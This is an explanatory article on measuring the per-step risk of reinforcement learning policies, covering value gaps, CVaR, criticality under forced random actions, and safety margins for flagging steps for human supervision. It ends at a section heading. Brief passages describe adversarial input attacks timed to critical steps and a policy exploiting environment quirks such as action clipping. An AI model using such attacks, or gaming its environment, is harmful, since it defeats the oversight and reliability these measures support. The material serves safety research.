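# Measuring the risk of reinforcement learning policies by the worst impact of each step

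## Policies, steps and the four meanings of worst case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The usual aim is the largest total on average. A program can achieve this and still occasionally make a choice that loses nearly everything. For example, a robot helicopter may hover well on most flights but crash on one. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how bad the outcome of a single step, or decision by the program, can be. The proposals differ, largely because "worst case" means different things in different papers.

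### States, actions, policies and values

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learner and decision maker is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. Fixed probabilities govern which state and reward come next, and they depend only on the current state and action. (If something further back still matters, the state has to include it.)

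Steps need not all last the same amount of time. The chapter's examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's motors to deciding whether to go to graduate school. Any measure of the danger of "one step" therefore depends on how the designer divides the task into steps, since a swerve can be one decision or several hundred.

An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an ending. The return, $G$, is the sum of the rewards over the episode. In a task that goes on forever this sum could be infinite, so researchers discount it, which means that they multiply each later reward by a further factor $\gamma$ below 1:

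$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Two averages describe how well things go under it:

$$V^\pi(s) = E_\pi[G \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = E_\pi[G \mid s, a].$$

The state value $V$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in that state, even if $\pi$ would choose a different one, and follows $\pi$ from the next step on. Most per-step measures of risk start from $Q$ because it isolates one decision. Isolating one decision requires an assumption about all the later ones. The policy the agent follows after the step in question is called the continuation policy.

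The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the policy's actions and their random outcomes. This relation is called the Bellman equation. In a short task, one can use it to work out the values by hand, starting at the end and going backwards.

### The bridge example

An agent stands at a fork between a road and a bridge. Taking the road gives a reward of 6 and ends the episode. The bridge has two halves, and in each the agent can walk or jump. Walking succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the agent slips, which gives −10 and ends the episode. Jumping always gives −10. Finishing the second half gives a reward of 10. There are no other rewards and no discounting.

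Take the policy that always walks. At the second half its value is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 8,$$

and at the first half, where success leads to a state worth 8, it is

$$0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 6.2.$$

| Where | Action | What happens | Action value if the agent walks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | road | return of 6, end | 6 |
| Fork | bridge | agent reaches the first half | 6.2 |
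| First half | walk | second half (0.9), or −10 and end (0.1) | 6.2 |
| First half | jump | −10, end | −10 |
| Second half | walk | 10 and end (0.9), or −10 and end (0.1) | 8 |
| Second half | jump | −10, end | −10 |

The bridge has an expected return of 6.2, which is 0.2 more than the road, so an agent that maximises expected return crosses the bridge even though the road has no danger. No single crossing returns 6.2, however. The agent gets 10 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and ends in the river with −10 with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

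### What the average hides

Expected return weights each loss by its probability, so a large but rare loss may lower it only slightly. A loss of 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 episodes lowers expected return by 0.1, which a slight gain in speed elsewhere can offset. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce an example by Heger from 1994 with two policies. Maximizing expected return selects the first policy, because its expected return is 311 and the second's is 310, apart from a small term common to both. But the first policy's return can be as low as 44, while the second's never falls below 310.

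The problem also arises outside toy cases. In the lecture slides *Safe RL*, Petrik (2023) uses the example of learning when to spray pesticide on a farm. Each episode lasts a year, no reliable simulator exists, and a failed crop can be catastrophic. He shows three policies with the same expected profit of $1,000 a season. One keeps its profits close to that figure, while the other two scatter them far more widely, a difference that would matter to a farmer with debts.

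García and Fernández object to the obvious remedy of penalising variance, the usual measure of spread, because variance counts a windfall as heavily as an equal loss and can understate severe events of low probability. Variance can even be low when risk is high. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) gives the example of a gambler who wins or loses one dollar at each step with equal probability and must stop at zero. Risk here is the probability of bankruptcy within the next $k$ steps. A gambler who is down to the last dollar or two has a high risk and a low variance, because there is little left to lose. A gambler with more than $k$ dollars has the highest variance and no risk of bankruptcy in that time.

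Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes and ignores the rest. At $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, it is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary expected return, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible return. The idea comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes. Value at risk, an older measure, is only the threshold at which the bad tail begins, so it ignores how bad outcomes get beyond that point. Petrik illustrates this with two distributions that have the same threshold, −8.2 at level 0.2.

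When a return can take only a few values, the definition needs some care. Suppose the return is −10 with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.15 and 10 otherwise. The worst tenth of outcomes then consists of all the −10s and an equal weight of 0s, so CVaR at level 0.1 is −5. A common shortcut is to average every outcome at or below the threshold. Here the threshold is 0, so the shortcut averages all the −10s and all the 0s, together a fifth of the outcomes, and gives −2.5. Petrik warns against exactly this error. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* gives a form that avoids it,

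$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du,$$

where $q(u)$ is the return below which a share $u$ of the outcomes lies. This version also changes smoothly with $\alpha$, whereas value at risk can jump.

In papers that work with costs, the worst outcomes lie in the upper tail instead of the lower one. The meaning of $\alpha$ can also change. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it in two ways within a few lines. Its first formula averages the worst $\alpha$ share of costs, and its second averages the worst $1-\alpha$ share. To interpret a CVaR "at 0.1", one therefore has to know which tail the average covers and how much of it.

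CVaR still summarizes returns, so it reflects only the harm that the rewards encode. Di Castro and colleagues also think it is a poor guide in the gambler's case. One alternative that doesn't use the return is to define risk as the probability that a policy ends up in an error state, where the episode ends with damage or injury. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) adopt this definition from earlier work. Someone must list the error states in advance, and the measure treats a dented bumper and a lost aircraft alike unless the list distinguishes them.

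### Four things a worst case can range over

Calling an outcome the worst implies that something could have been different. The literature considers four things that could differ, and the bridge example can illustrate all four.

The worst case can be the agent's own worst action, which on the bridge is to jump. A competent policy never jumps, so this worst case matters when the agent might depart from its policy because the policy has a flaw, something interferes with the controls, or the agent is still learning. Many learning methods occasionally take a random action to discover what it does, and García and Fernández observe that on a helicopter this can mean constant crashes. They add that an agent without outside knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. The risks of the domain, the policy and exploration are distinct. Domain risk is the danger the bridge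 poses to any agent that crosses it. Policy risk is how much of that danger the agent's policy exposes it to, and a policy that takes the road avoids it entirely. An agent that jumps to find out what jumping does adds exploration risk, which can disappear once training stops.

The second possible meaning of "worst case" is the worst that chance in the environment can do. When the agent's actions are fixed, the worst case is that it slips as it walks. Petrik calls this kind of chance aleatory uncertainty, and in his farm example it is the weather. The strictest way to handle it is the minimax criterion, which ranks policies by their worst possible outcome, however unlikely, and CVaR is a milder alternative.

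The probabilities themselves may also be wrong. The figure of 0.1 for a slip has to come from somewhere, and in practice it comes from a limited number of observed steps. If the true figure is 0.11, the bridge is worth about 5.84 and the road is the better choice. After 3,600 observed steps the standard error of the estimate is still half a percentage point, so even a patient experimenter would struggle to settle the matter. Petrik's term for this is epistemic uncertainty, and his example is the unknown response of the pests to the pesticide. The standard treatment, which García and Fernández set out, is to write down a set $P$ of models that might be true and look for the policy whose expected return is best under the least favourable of them:

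$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in P} E_{\pi,p}[G].$$

The expectation stays inside the formula. Ordinary bad luck is averaged as before, and only the choice of model is pessimistic.

Some papers use one word for both chance and ignorance. *R2L* (2025), for instance, uses "risk" for variability from either source. This has some mathematical justification. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, showed that a CVaR objective equals the expected cost under worst-case modelling errors within a budget. In a small example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), a transition to a costly state has probability 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the budget lets an imaginary adversary multiply probabilities by up to ten, so the adversary makes the costly transition certain. The expected cost is then 10, which is also the optimal CVaR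 of the original problem.

The two computations are equivalent, but the two kinds of uncertainty still differ, because data can remove ignorance but not luck. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates them in an experiment where an agent drives across a grid to a target, and a short route leads through a hazard cell that it has observed $k$ times. Two versions of the agent use the same CVaR rule. One applies it to a single best estimate of the crash probability, and the other applies it to a set of probabilities compatible with the observations. When $k$ is small, the first version is unsafe despite using CVaR, because its estimate is poor, while the second avoids the shortcut. Once the crash probability is well known, CVaR leads both versions to avoid the shortcut.

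Last, the worst case can range over the situations the agent meets. A policy's expected return is normally an average over a distribution of starting states, so it can hide a rare bad start just as it hides a rare slip. An agent that started halfway across the bridge, for example, could not choose the road. The agent's inputs can also mislead it. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), policies built to withstand random disturbances such as sensor noise can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an algorithm has altered to cause a mistake. To handle unfamiliar states, García and Fernández (2012) have the agent store the states it has experienced. A new state gets a risk of 1 if it is further than a set distance from all of them, and every other state gets a risk of 0. This method flags new states even though they are often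 harmless, and it needs a measure of distance that suits the task.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Taking the road removes the danger of a slip, but it does not help a pilot program that might mistake the bridge for the road in fog. More data would correct the estimated probability of a slip but would not make slips less frequent.

### What happens afterwards, and compared with what

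Every per-step measure also depends on two further choices, which papers do not always state prominently. One is the continuation policy, which is how the agent is assumed to act after the step. Walking onto the first half of the bridge is worth 6.2 if the agent also walks the second half, but −10 if it is certain to jump there. Under a measure that assumes flawless behaviour afterwards, a step will therefore count as safe even if it is safe only for an agent that makes no further mistakes.

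The other choice is what to compare the return with. A return of −10 is 20 below a clean crossing, 16 below the road and 10 below zero, and each figure is a defensible measure of the loss. Di Castro and colleagues subtract the state's own expected return from the agent's actual return and apply a function such as the square to the difference. By that standard, a state in which disaster is already certain carries no risk, since the return always matches its expectation. They also suggest using the average value over all the states that the policy visits as the reference instead, and that state does stand out against this average.

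## The value gap between the best and the worst action

The simplest way to put a number on the danger of a single step is to compare the best action available there with the worst. The value gap in a state $s$ is the highest action value minus the lowest:

$$\mathrm{gap}(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Papers also call this gap state importance or riskiness. It is zero where every action leads to the same expected return, and large where one wrong action would lose most of the return the agent could still get. Many reinforcement learning programs already estimate $Q$ to choose their actions, so computing the gap takes one subtraction per step, and nobody has to list the dangerous states beforehand. The gap reflects the agent's worst action but not the worst random outcome, because $Q$ averages over random outcomes.

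### The gap on the bridge

For the agent that always walks, the gaps follow directly from the action values.

| Where | Best action | Worst action | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | bridge, 6.2 | road, 6 | 0.2 |
| First half | walk, 6.2 | jump, −10 | 16.2 |
| Second half | walk, 8 | jump, −10 | 18 |

The two large numbers are sensible, since a jump on either half would lose nearly everything. The gap of 0.2 at the fork is harder to accept, because it makes the decision look almost unimportant. That decision determines whether the agent faces the 19% chance of ending in the river, and the "worst" action is the safe one.

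Part of the explanation is averaging, because the 19% has already disappeared into the figure of 6.2. The rest is the continuation policy. The gap allows for one wrong action and then has the agent walk perfectly. Suppose instead that it jumps by mistake one time in ten on each half. The second half is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10) = 6.2 and the first half about 3.12, so the road becomes the better choice and the gap at the fork grows to 2.88. If the agent is certain to jump, the gap is 16. (Criticality, the subject of the next section, deals with several wrong actions in a row.)

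The gap is also in units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every gap by ten, so a threshold for "dangerous" that suits one task may not suit another whose rewards are on a different scale.

### Choosing when to advise and what to show

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used the gap to decide when a trained agent should advise a beginner. The teacher could suggest an action only a limited number of times. In the video game Pac-Man the limit was 1,000, or about half the steps in one well-played game. In the simplest schedule, the teacher gave advice in the first states the student met. In another, it waited for states where the gap, computed from its own action values, reached a threshold. Waiting generally helped, but the results of the two schedules differed significantly in only four of six pairings of teacher and student in Pac-Man. The comparison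 also favours the gap a little, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best.

Students did even better when they announced their next action and the teacher stepped in only to correct a mistake in an important state. The gap measures how much value a mistake would lose, but not how likely it is. On the second half of the bridge, the gap is 18 both for an agent that never jumps and for one that jumps every other time.

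The formula comes from a 1996 dissertation by Clouse, who used it to approximate how confident a learner was in a state. Torrey and Taylor argue that it is a better measure of importance than of confidence when the action values come from a fully trained teacher. Later work again confuses confidence with consequence.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the same formula to show people what an agent can do. Their program ran 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 steps each, taken around the states with the largest gaps. They did this for three agents, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, and asked 40 participants which agent in each pair they would choose to play for them. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with these clips as with random ones, although only one of the three pairs showed a significant difference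 on its own. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds ratio was about 3. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses the same formula as the baseline in a user study.

These experiments show that the gap finds informative scenes, but not that it measures risk. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents that differ greatly in overall ability can behave alike in their most important states, so their summaries look the same. Amir and Amir themselves doubt that the measure makes sense where many actions are available, because no agent would ever consider the worst one. In chess, for example, most positions would have a large gap because they offer some way to give away the queen.

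Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one instead. They call a state critical if

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

exceeds a threshold, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions this is always half the value gap, so on the bridge it changes nothing except the scale. With more actions the measures come apart. If nine actions are worth 8 and a tenth is worth −10, the value gap is 18 but the best action beats the average by only 1.8. The average is a reasonable yardstick if the agent might slip into a random action. It is a poor one if somebody might pick the worst action on purpose.

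In their main study, 60 participants judged two driving policies that crashed at similar rates, once per 700 time steps and once per 640. The second policy had less training and failed in a few simple traffic situations. Participants who had seen ten critical states from each policy were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. Participants who had instead watched a one-minute drive or seen a set of random states showed no significant difference. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

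In an earlier study in the same paper, with 72 participants and the game Pong, Huang and colleagues found that people's stated trust did not fall significantly when a true critical state was left out of the set, whereas a visibly wrong action lowered it sharply. This is a weakness because a missing scene is hard to notice, and the scenes shown depend on the agent's own value estimates. A driving agent that has never learned to stop at red lights will have a small gap at a red light, so that scene may be left out.

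An attacker wants the agent to choose badly in these same states. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes an attack that changes the agent's inputs only at selected time steps. In five Atari games, it reduced the reward as much as attacking every step did, with a quarter as many interventions. So, at least in those games, a minority of steps accounted for most of the potential loss of reward, but this does not show that the value gap is the best way to find them.

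### Riskiness without action values

*Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) calls the value gap "riskiness" and describes it as the impact of the worst-case scenario at each step. It is one of five measures in the paper's "interestingness" analysis, which picks out moments that a human supervisor might want to examine. The other four track how good the situation is, whether it is improving, how confident the agent is in its choice, and whether rewards match its predictions.

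Their test was a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent commands a small force and must destroy a command centre at the far end of the map. On the way, it can capture guarded buildings that provide reinforcements, either tanks or aircraft. The enemy units at the centre cannot shoot at aircraft. The agent destroyed the centre in 36% of 1,000 test games, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the rest.

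The agent had learned a policy and an estimate of the state value $V$, but no action values, so Sequeira and colleagues could not compute the gap. They substituted

$$R = 2(p_1 - p_2) - 1,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the policy gives to its most likely and second most likely actions. $R$ runs from −1 to 1.

This formula measures how decided the policy is, regardless of the consequences. An agent that has fully learned to prefer the bridge takes it with probability 1, so $R$ at the fork is 1, the highest possible riskiness, although the value gap there is 0.2. Suppose that on the first half the agent can walk equally safely on the left or the right, chooses each side half the time, and never jumps. Then $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$ and $R$ is −1, the lowest possible riskiness, although a jump would still reduce the value by 16.2. With three or more actions, neither the value nor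 the probability of the worst one appears in the formula. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the measure might help to identify an action much less likely than all the others, but it cannot do that if two other actions tie for most likely.

They also expected the result to resemble their measure of confidence, which uses the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities. Their own figures bear this out. They grouped the games into seven clusters using only the interestingness measures, averaged each measure within a cluster, and then looked at what the agent had done in each. (Marines and marauders are two kinds of infantry.)

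| What happened in the cluster | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack the centre or a guarded building and fail | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Marauders gain tanks, then wander | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Marines attack an exposed centre, or die attacking a guarded building | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Marines gain tanks and die in a second attack; the tanks wander | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Marines gain aircraft, which destroy the centre | 0.36 | 0.36 |
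| The same, but all the marines die (three games) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Marines capture both buildings, gain tanks, then wander | −0.25 | −0.17 |

The two columns never differ by more than 0.13, and their correlation is 0.998. "Riskiness" is highest in the games where the agent has aircraft that the centre's defenders cannot hit, and lowest where it has tanks that it has not learned to use. The true value gap may well be large when a win is close, since a bad action could lose a lot of value, but these numbers are not evidence of that. Sequeira and colleagues' commentary on the clusters discusses the other four measures but not riskiness. Their most useful finding about the agent, that it had mastered aircraft but not tanks, came from the confidence measure.

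A follow-up, *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), added the game Breakout and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It kept the definition and the substitute, even though its Breakout agent did learn action values.

There is one setting in which probabilities can legitimately stand in for values. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the training rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can while still earning a high return. The ideal policy of this kind gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how much randomness is worth and $Q$ includes the bonus for it. Taking logarithms gives

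$$\tau \ln \frac{\pi(a_{\text{best}}\mid s)}{\pi(a_{\text{worst}}\mid s)} = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

so the gap is recoverable from the policy, provided that one uses the least likely action and not the second most likely. Huang and colleagues trained their policies in this way for a related reason. An ordinary policy may be almost deterministic everywhere, so every state would look critical. They still found action values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the environment, such as the clipping of extreme actions, to raise its entropy.

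The Hopper results fit this account. Sequeira and Gervasio trained that robot with a maximum-entropy method, and its confidence in controlling the foot joint tracked how much moving the foot mattered. Confidence peaked as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect.

*CARL* (2025) reports the reverse for an agent that answers questions by searching for information. The experiment resampled the agent's actions in 294 states from 70 tasks and recorded how much the final reward varied. In over half the states the reward barely changed, and in about 10% its standard deviation exceeded 0.4. The agent was less decided (its policy had higher entropy) in the states where the choice mattered, so a rule that flags low entropy would have tended to miss them. Some of this may come from the method. If the new actions are drawn from the agent's own policy,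 a decided agent repeats the same action and the reward hardly varies, however bad the alternatives are. The value gap, unlike resampling, also includes actions that the agent would never take.

### Errors in the estimated gap

Access to action values does not remove the difficulty, because the gap depends on the value of the worst action, which is usually the one with the least data, since competent agents seldom take it. Torrey and Taylor's agents took a random action 5% of the time. With 18 actions, the full set in Atari games, exploration at that rate would try each action fewer than three times in 1,000 visits to a state. The rest of its estimated value is extrapolated from other states and actions. The data can also miss whole regions of the state space. In one inventory-management experiment in *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026), the exploring policy reached only one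 corner of it. Some methods also bias the estimate on purpose. Conservative Q-learning, for instance, lowers the values of actions absent from the data, which tends to widen the gap.

An error that shifts the values of the best and worst actions equally does not change the gap between them. In the main experiment of *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL*, the learned values were about 0.1 too high, mostly because of a shift common to the actions being compared.

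Errors that differ between actions do not cancel. Write each estimate as $\hat Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \varepsilon_a$, where the errors $\varepsilon_a$ average zero. The maximum tends to pick an action with a lucky error and the minimum an action with an unlucky one, so

$$E\big[\max_a \hat Q - \min_a \hat Q\big] \;\ge\; \max_a Q - \min_a Q.$$

Noise therefore produces an estimated gap even when the true gap is zero. If all the actions are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected estimates of the gap are as follows.

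| Number of actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13σ | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 2.06σ | 1.03σ |
| 18 | 3.64σ | 1.82σ |
| 200 | 5.49σ | 2.75σ |

With 18 actions, a completely unimportant state has an expected gap of about 3.6σ. Comparing the best action with the average, as Huang and colleagues do, halves this bias. In practice, a neural network's errors are partly shared between actions, and the shared part cancels. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the figures in the table are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, so at $r = 0.75$ the gap for 18 actions is still about 1.8σ.

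The bias also affects some states more than others. Adding independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the values in the bridge example raises the expected gap at the fork from 0.2 to about 1.14, but leaves the gap on the first half at 16.2. Noise therefore mainly raises the ranking of states that don't matter. The bias also grows with the number of available actions. In Pac-Man some moves are blocked in most places, so with equally good moves the expected gap would be 1.13σ in a corridor with two exits and 2.06σ at a crossing with four. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that researchers define importance differently from one environment to another because the available actions influence it. The same problem arises between states of a single environment. A program that keeps only the largest gaps from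 thousands of states will also tend to keep the largest errors.

One correction is to use two independent sets of estimates. The first selects the best and worst actions, and the second supplies the values to subtract. The expected result is zero when all the actions are equally good, and it never exceeds the true gap, because no two actions differ by more than that. However, this method underestimates the gap when the first set selects the wrong actions, and two networks trained on the same data are not really independent.

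*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) contains a cruder check on the critic, the network that estimates the values. The check sorts recorded steps by their episode's return and compares the critic's values for the top fifth with those for the bottom fifth. If the difference falls to zero, the values are severely distorted. But the check compares different states, so a critic could pass it easily and still be wrong about what happens when the agent jumps.

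The direct way to measure the gap is to force each action in turn, let the policy continue from there and average the returns. *Zero Collapse* (2026) does this in a simulated auction by fixing one state and varying the agent's bid from 0 to 10. The return from the later rounds averaged about 10 after a losing bid and about 20 after a winning one. On the bridge, a single run would be enough to measure the value of the worst action, since every forced jump returns −10. The fork would need far more runs. The return of a crossing has a standard deviation of about 7.8, so reducing the standard error to 0.1, half the size of the gap, takes roughly 6,200 crossings. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, because forcing jumps on a real bridge would be unacceptable.

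Even if the value gap is estimated accurately, the states it flags may not be those where interference does the most harm. *Learning When to Think* (2026) examines this question for a different flag, the amount of internal computation an agent chooses to spend before each action. The experiment cut computation short in the states where the agent had chosen to think longest, then in an equal number of random states, and compared the loss of return. The paper cautions that this comparison mixes the effect of the altered decisions with the effect of reaching different states afterwards. To isolate one decision, it proposes measuring the change on a fixed set of saved states, with the same policy followed after that decision. Researchers could test the value gap in the same way, by forcing the lowest-valued action in high-gap states and in random ones.

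## Criticality measured by random actions

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how dangerous a moment is by making the agent act at random for a few steps and recording how much return it loses. They call the average loss true criticality. Estimating it takes many simulated replays, which is too slow for an agent in operation, so they use the value gap, or something close to it, as a faster proxy and check how well it predicts the true loss. Earlier evaluations had mostly disturbed the agent at the steps that scored highest on a metric, which can expose false alarms but cannot reveal dangerous steps with low scores.

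### Forcing random actions

Take a policy $\pi$ and a modified policy $\pi'$ that differs from it only at $n$ consecutive steps, starting at step $t$. At those steps $\pi'$ picks uniformly at random among all the available actions, including the one $\pi$ would have chosen. True criticality is

$$c(t,n) = E_{\pi}[G_t] - E_{\pi'}[G_t],$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. The estimate works as follows.

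1. Run the agent to step $t$ and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent carry on under its own policy and record the return.
3. Reload the saved state, force $n$ random actions, hand control back to the policy and record the return again.
4. Repeat the forced run with fresh random actions, average the results, and subtract that average from the undisturbed return.

With ten actions and $n = 16$ there are $10^{16}$ possible sequences, so the method samples them. Grushin and colleagues ran at least ten trials for each estimate and stopped once they were 95% confident that the average was within 0.2 of the true value. They counted rewards for only 459 steps, because with a discount factor of 0.99 later rewards have a weight below 1%.

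The tests used two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. Each game had one agent trained with APE-X, which learns action values, and one trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities. The Pong agents were almost perfect, while the Beamrider agents played at an intermediate level.

### Random actions on the bridge

For the agent that always walks, true criticality is easy to work out by hand.

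| Where | 1 random action | 2 random actions | 3 random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.1 | 4.15 | 6.175 |
| First half | 8.1 | 12.15 | 12.15 |
| Second half | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At the fork, one random action sends the agent down the road half the time, so its expected return falls from 6.2 to 6.1. With two random actions, it takes the road half the time and gets 6. Otherwise it steps onto the bridge and chooses randomly between walking, which returns 6.2, and jumping, which returns −10, for an average of −1.9. The expected return is then 2.05, a loss of 4.15. Two random actions therefore reveal a danger at the fork that a single wrong action does not.

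When $n = 1$ and the agent always takes its best action, true criticality is the best action value minus the average action value, which is the quantity Huang and colleagues used. Grushin and colleagues add the number of wrong actions as a parameter, and they give a way to measure the loss without relying on the agent's own value estimates.

### From a proxy to a safety margin

Grushin and colleagues used the value gap as the proxy for the APE-X agents. For the A3C agents, they used the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest action probabilities, which would be proportional to the value gap under maximum-entropy training.

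The researchers ran 1,000 episodes for each agent and examined one step in each. They chose the step at random in half the episodes. High proxy values are rare, so in the other half they chose steps that covered the range of values evenly. At each step they recorded the proxy and estimated the true criticality of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They then smoothed these points into a distribution of true criticality for each proxy value and used its 95th percentile as an upper bound.

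The safety margin at a tolerance $\zeta$ is the largest $n$ tested for which the bound is at or below $\zeta$ at that $n$ and at every smaller $n$ tested. Once the margins are in a lookup table, a running agent can find its current margin from its current proxy value alone. Collecting the data for all four agents took about a week on a machine with one graphics card.

*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a two-page summary by the same researchers that first appeared at a conference in 2023, expresses the confidence as $\alpha = 0.05$. The margin is then the number of random actions for which true criticality exceeds the tolerance in less than 5% of situations with the same proxy value. Because true criticality is an average over random actions and their outcomes, the 5% does not limit how often a single episode goes badly. On the bridge, where the exact losses are known, the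 margin at the fork is 2 at a tolerance of 5. Yet an agent that takes two random actions there ends in the river about 30% of the time, compared with 19% if it follows its policy.

The relation between proxy and true criticality was noisy. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, one random action did little harm unless the proxy was above 5, but 16 did noticeable harm even at a proxy value of 1. With up to four random actions, many steps with the highest proxy values had a true criticality near zero. In Pong, the A3C agent's loss from four random actions did not rise steadily with the proxy. Its network seemed to underrate situations with proxy values between 4 and 8, although the agent won nearly every point.

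False alarms hardly move the 95th percentile, but missed dangers push it up. A poor proxy therefore produces small margins, which make safe situations look unsafe. This is cautious, but constant warnings are of little use to an operator.

More random actions did not always do more harm, either. For the APE-X agent in Pong, the bound for 32 random actions was almost always below the bound for 16. After regaining control, the agent sometimes failed to recover and lost a second point, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. The rule that every smaller $n$ must also stay within the tolerance guards against such reversals, but only for the tested values of $n$.

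Grushin and colleagues computed the bounds from part of the data and tested them on 200 held-out points. True criticality exceeded the bound in 0% to 7% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and $n$, which is close to the intended 5%. These rates are averages over many proxy values. They roughly estimate that where data are sparse, the confidence could fall 8 to 10 percentage points short of 95%. They also discarded the 5% of points with the highest proxy values because the data there were too sparse, so the lookup tables do not cover those values.

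### The Beamrider result

In their main result, Grushin and colleagues report that 47% of the A3C agent's losses in Beamrider, meaning the moments when its ship was destroyed, occurred at the lowest 5% of safety margins. They infer that supervising 5% of the agent's decisions could prevent almost half of these losses.

In 47% of cases, the proxy's value just before the ship's destruction was among the top 5% of all values. A flag unrelated to danger would have caught 5% of cases, so the proxy did more than nine times better than chance. For the APE-X agent, the share was 22%. Margins fall as the proxy rises, so ranking steps by the raw proxy would pick out essentially the same steps as ranking them by margin. The random-action experiments make the numbers interpretable, but the 47% does not depend on them.

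No one took control at the flagged steps, so the share of losses that supervision would prevent could be lower or higher than 47%. It could be lower because a flag one step before destruction may come too late, and higher because some of the other losses may have been flagged earlier. The average margins over 100 episodes show how much warning there was.

| Tolerance | Agent | 1 step before destruction | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Episode average |
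|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

Four steps before the end, the A3C agent's margin was already well below its average, while the APE-X agent's margin was close to average and dropped only in the last two steps. Since a step in an Atari game lasts a fraction of a second, a human supervisor could not have reacted to either warning, though an automatic fallback might have. False alarms also matter, because 5% of a 2,000-step episode is 100 steps.

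True criticality measures how much the expected return drops when the agent acts randomly instead of following its policy, so it is low when the policy itself is about to cause the disaster. Suppose an agent on the bridge always jumps on the first half but would walk on the second. Its expected return on the first half is −10, and one random action raises it to −1.9, so its true criticality there is −8.1. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that the proxy usually stays high at such moments, because the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. The resulting flag is a false alarm by their definition, but a supervisor needs it. They leave a definition without this conflict to future work.

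Supervising a few selected steps also assumes that failures come from a few decisive mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), an analysis of agents on long tasks such as software engineering, suggests that this is often untrue. It found no single decisive mistake in 588 failed runs, 23% of all runs. Another 14% of runs succeeded despite a mistake that had looked decisive.

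### Why the actions are random

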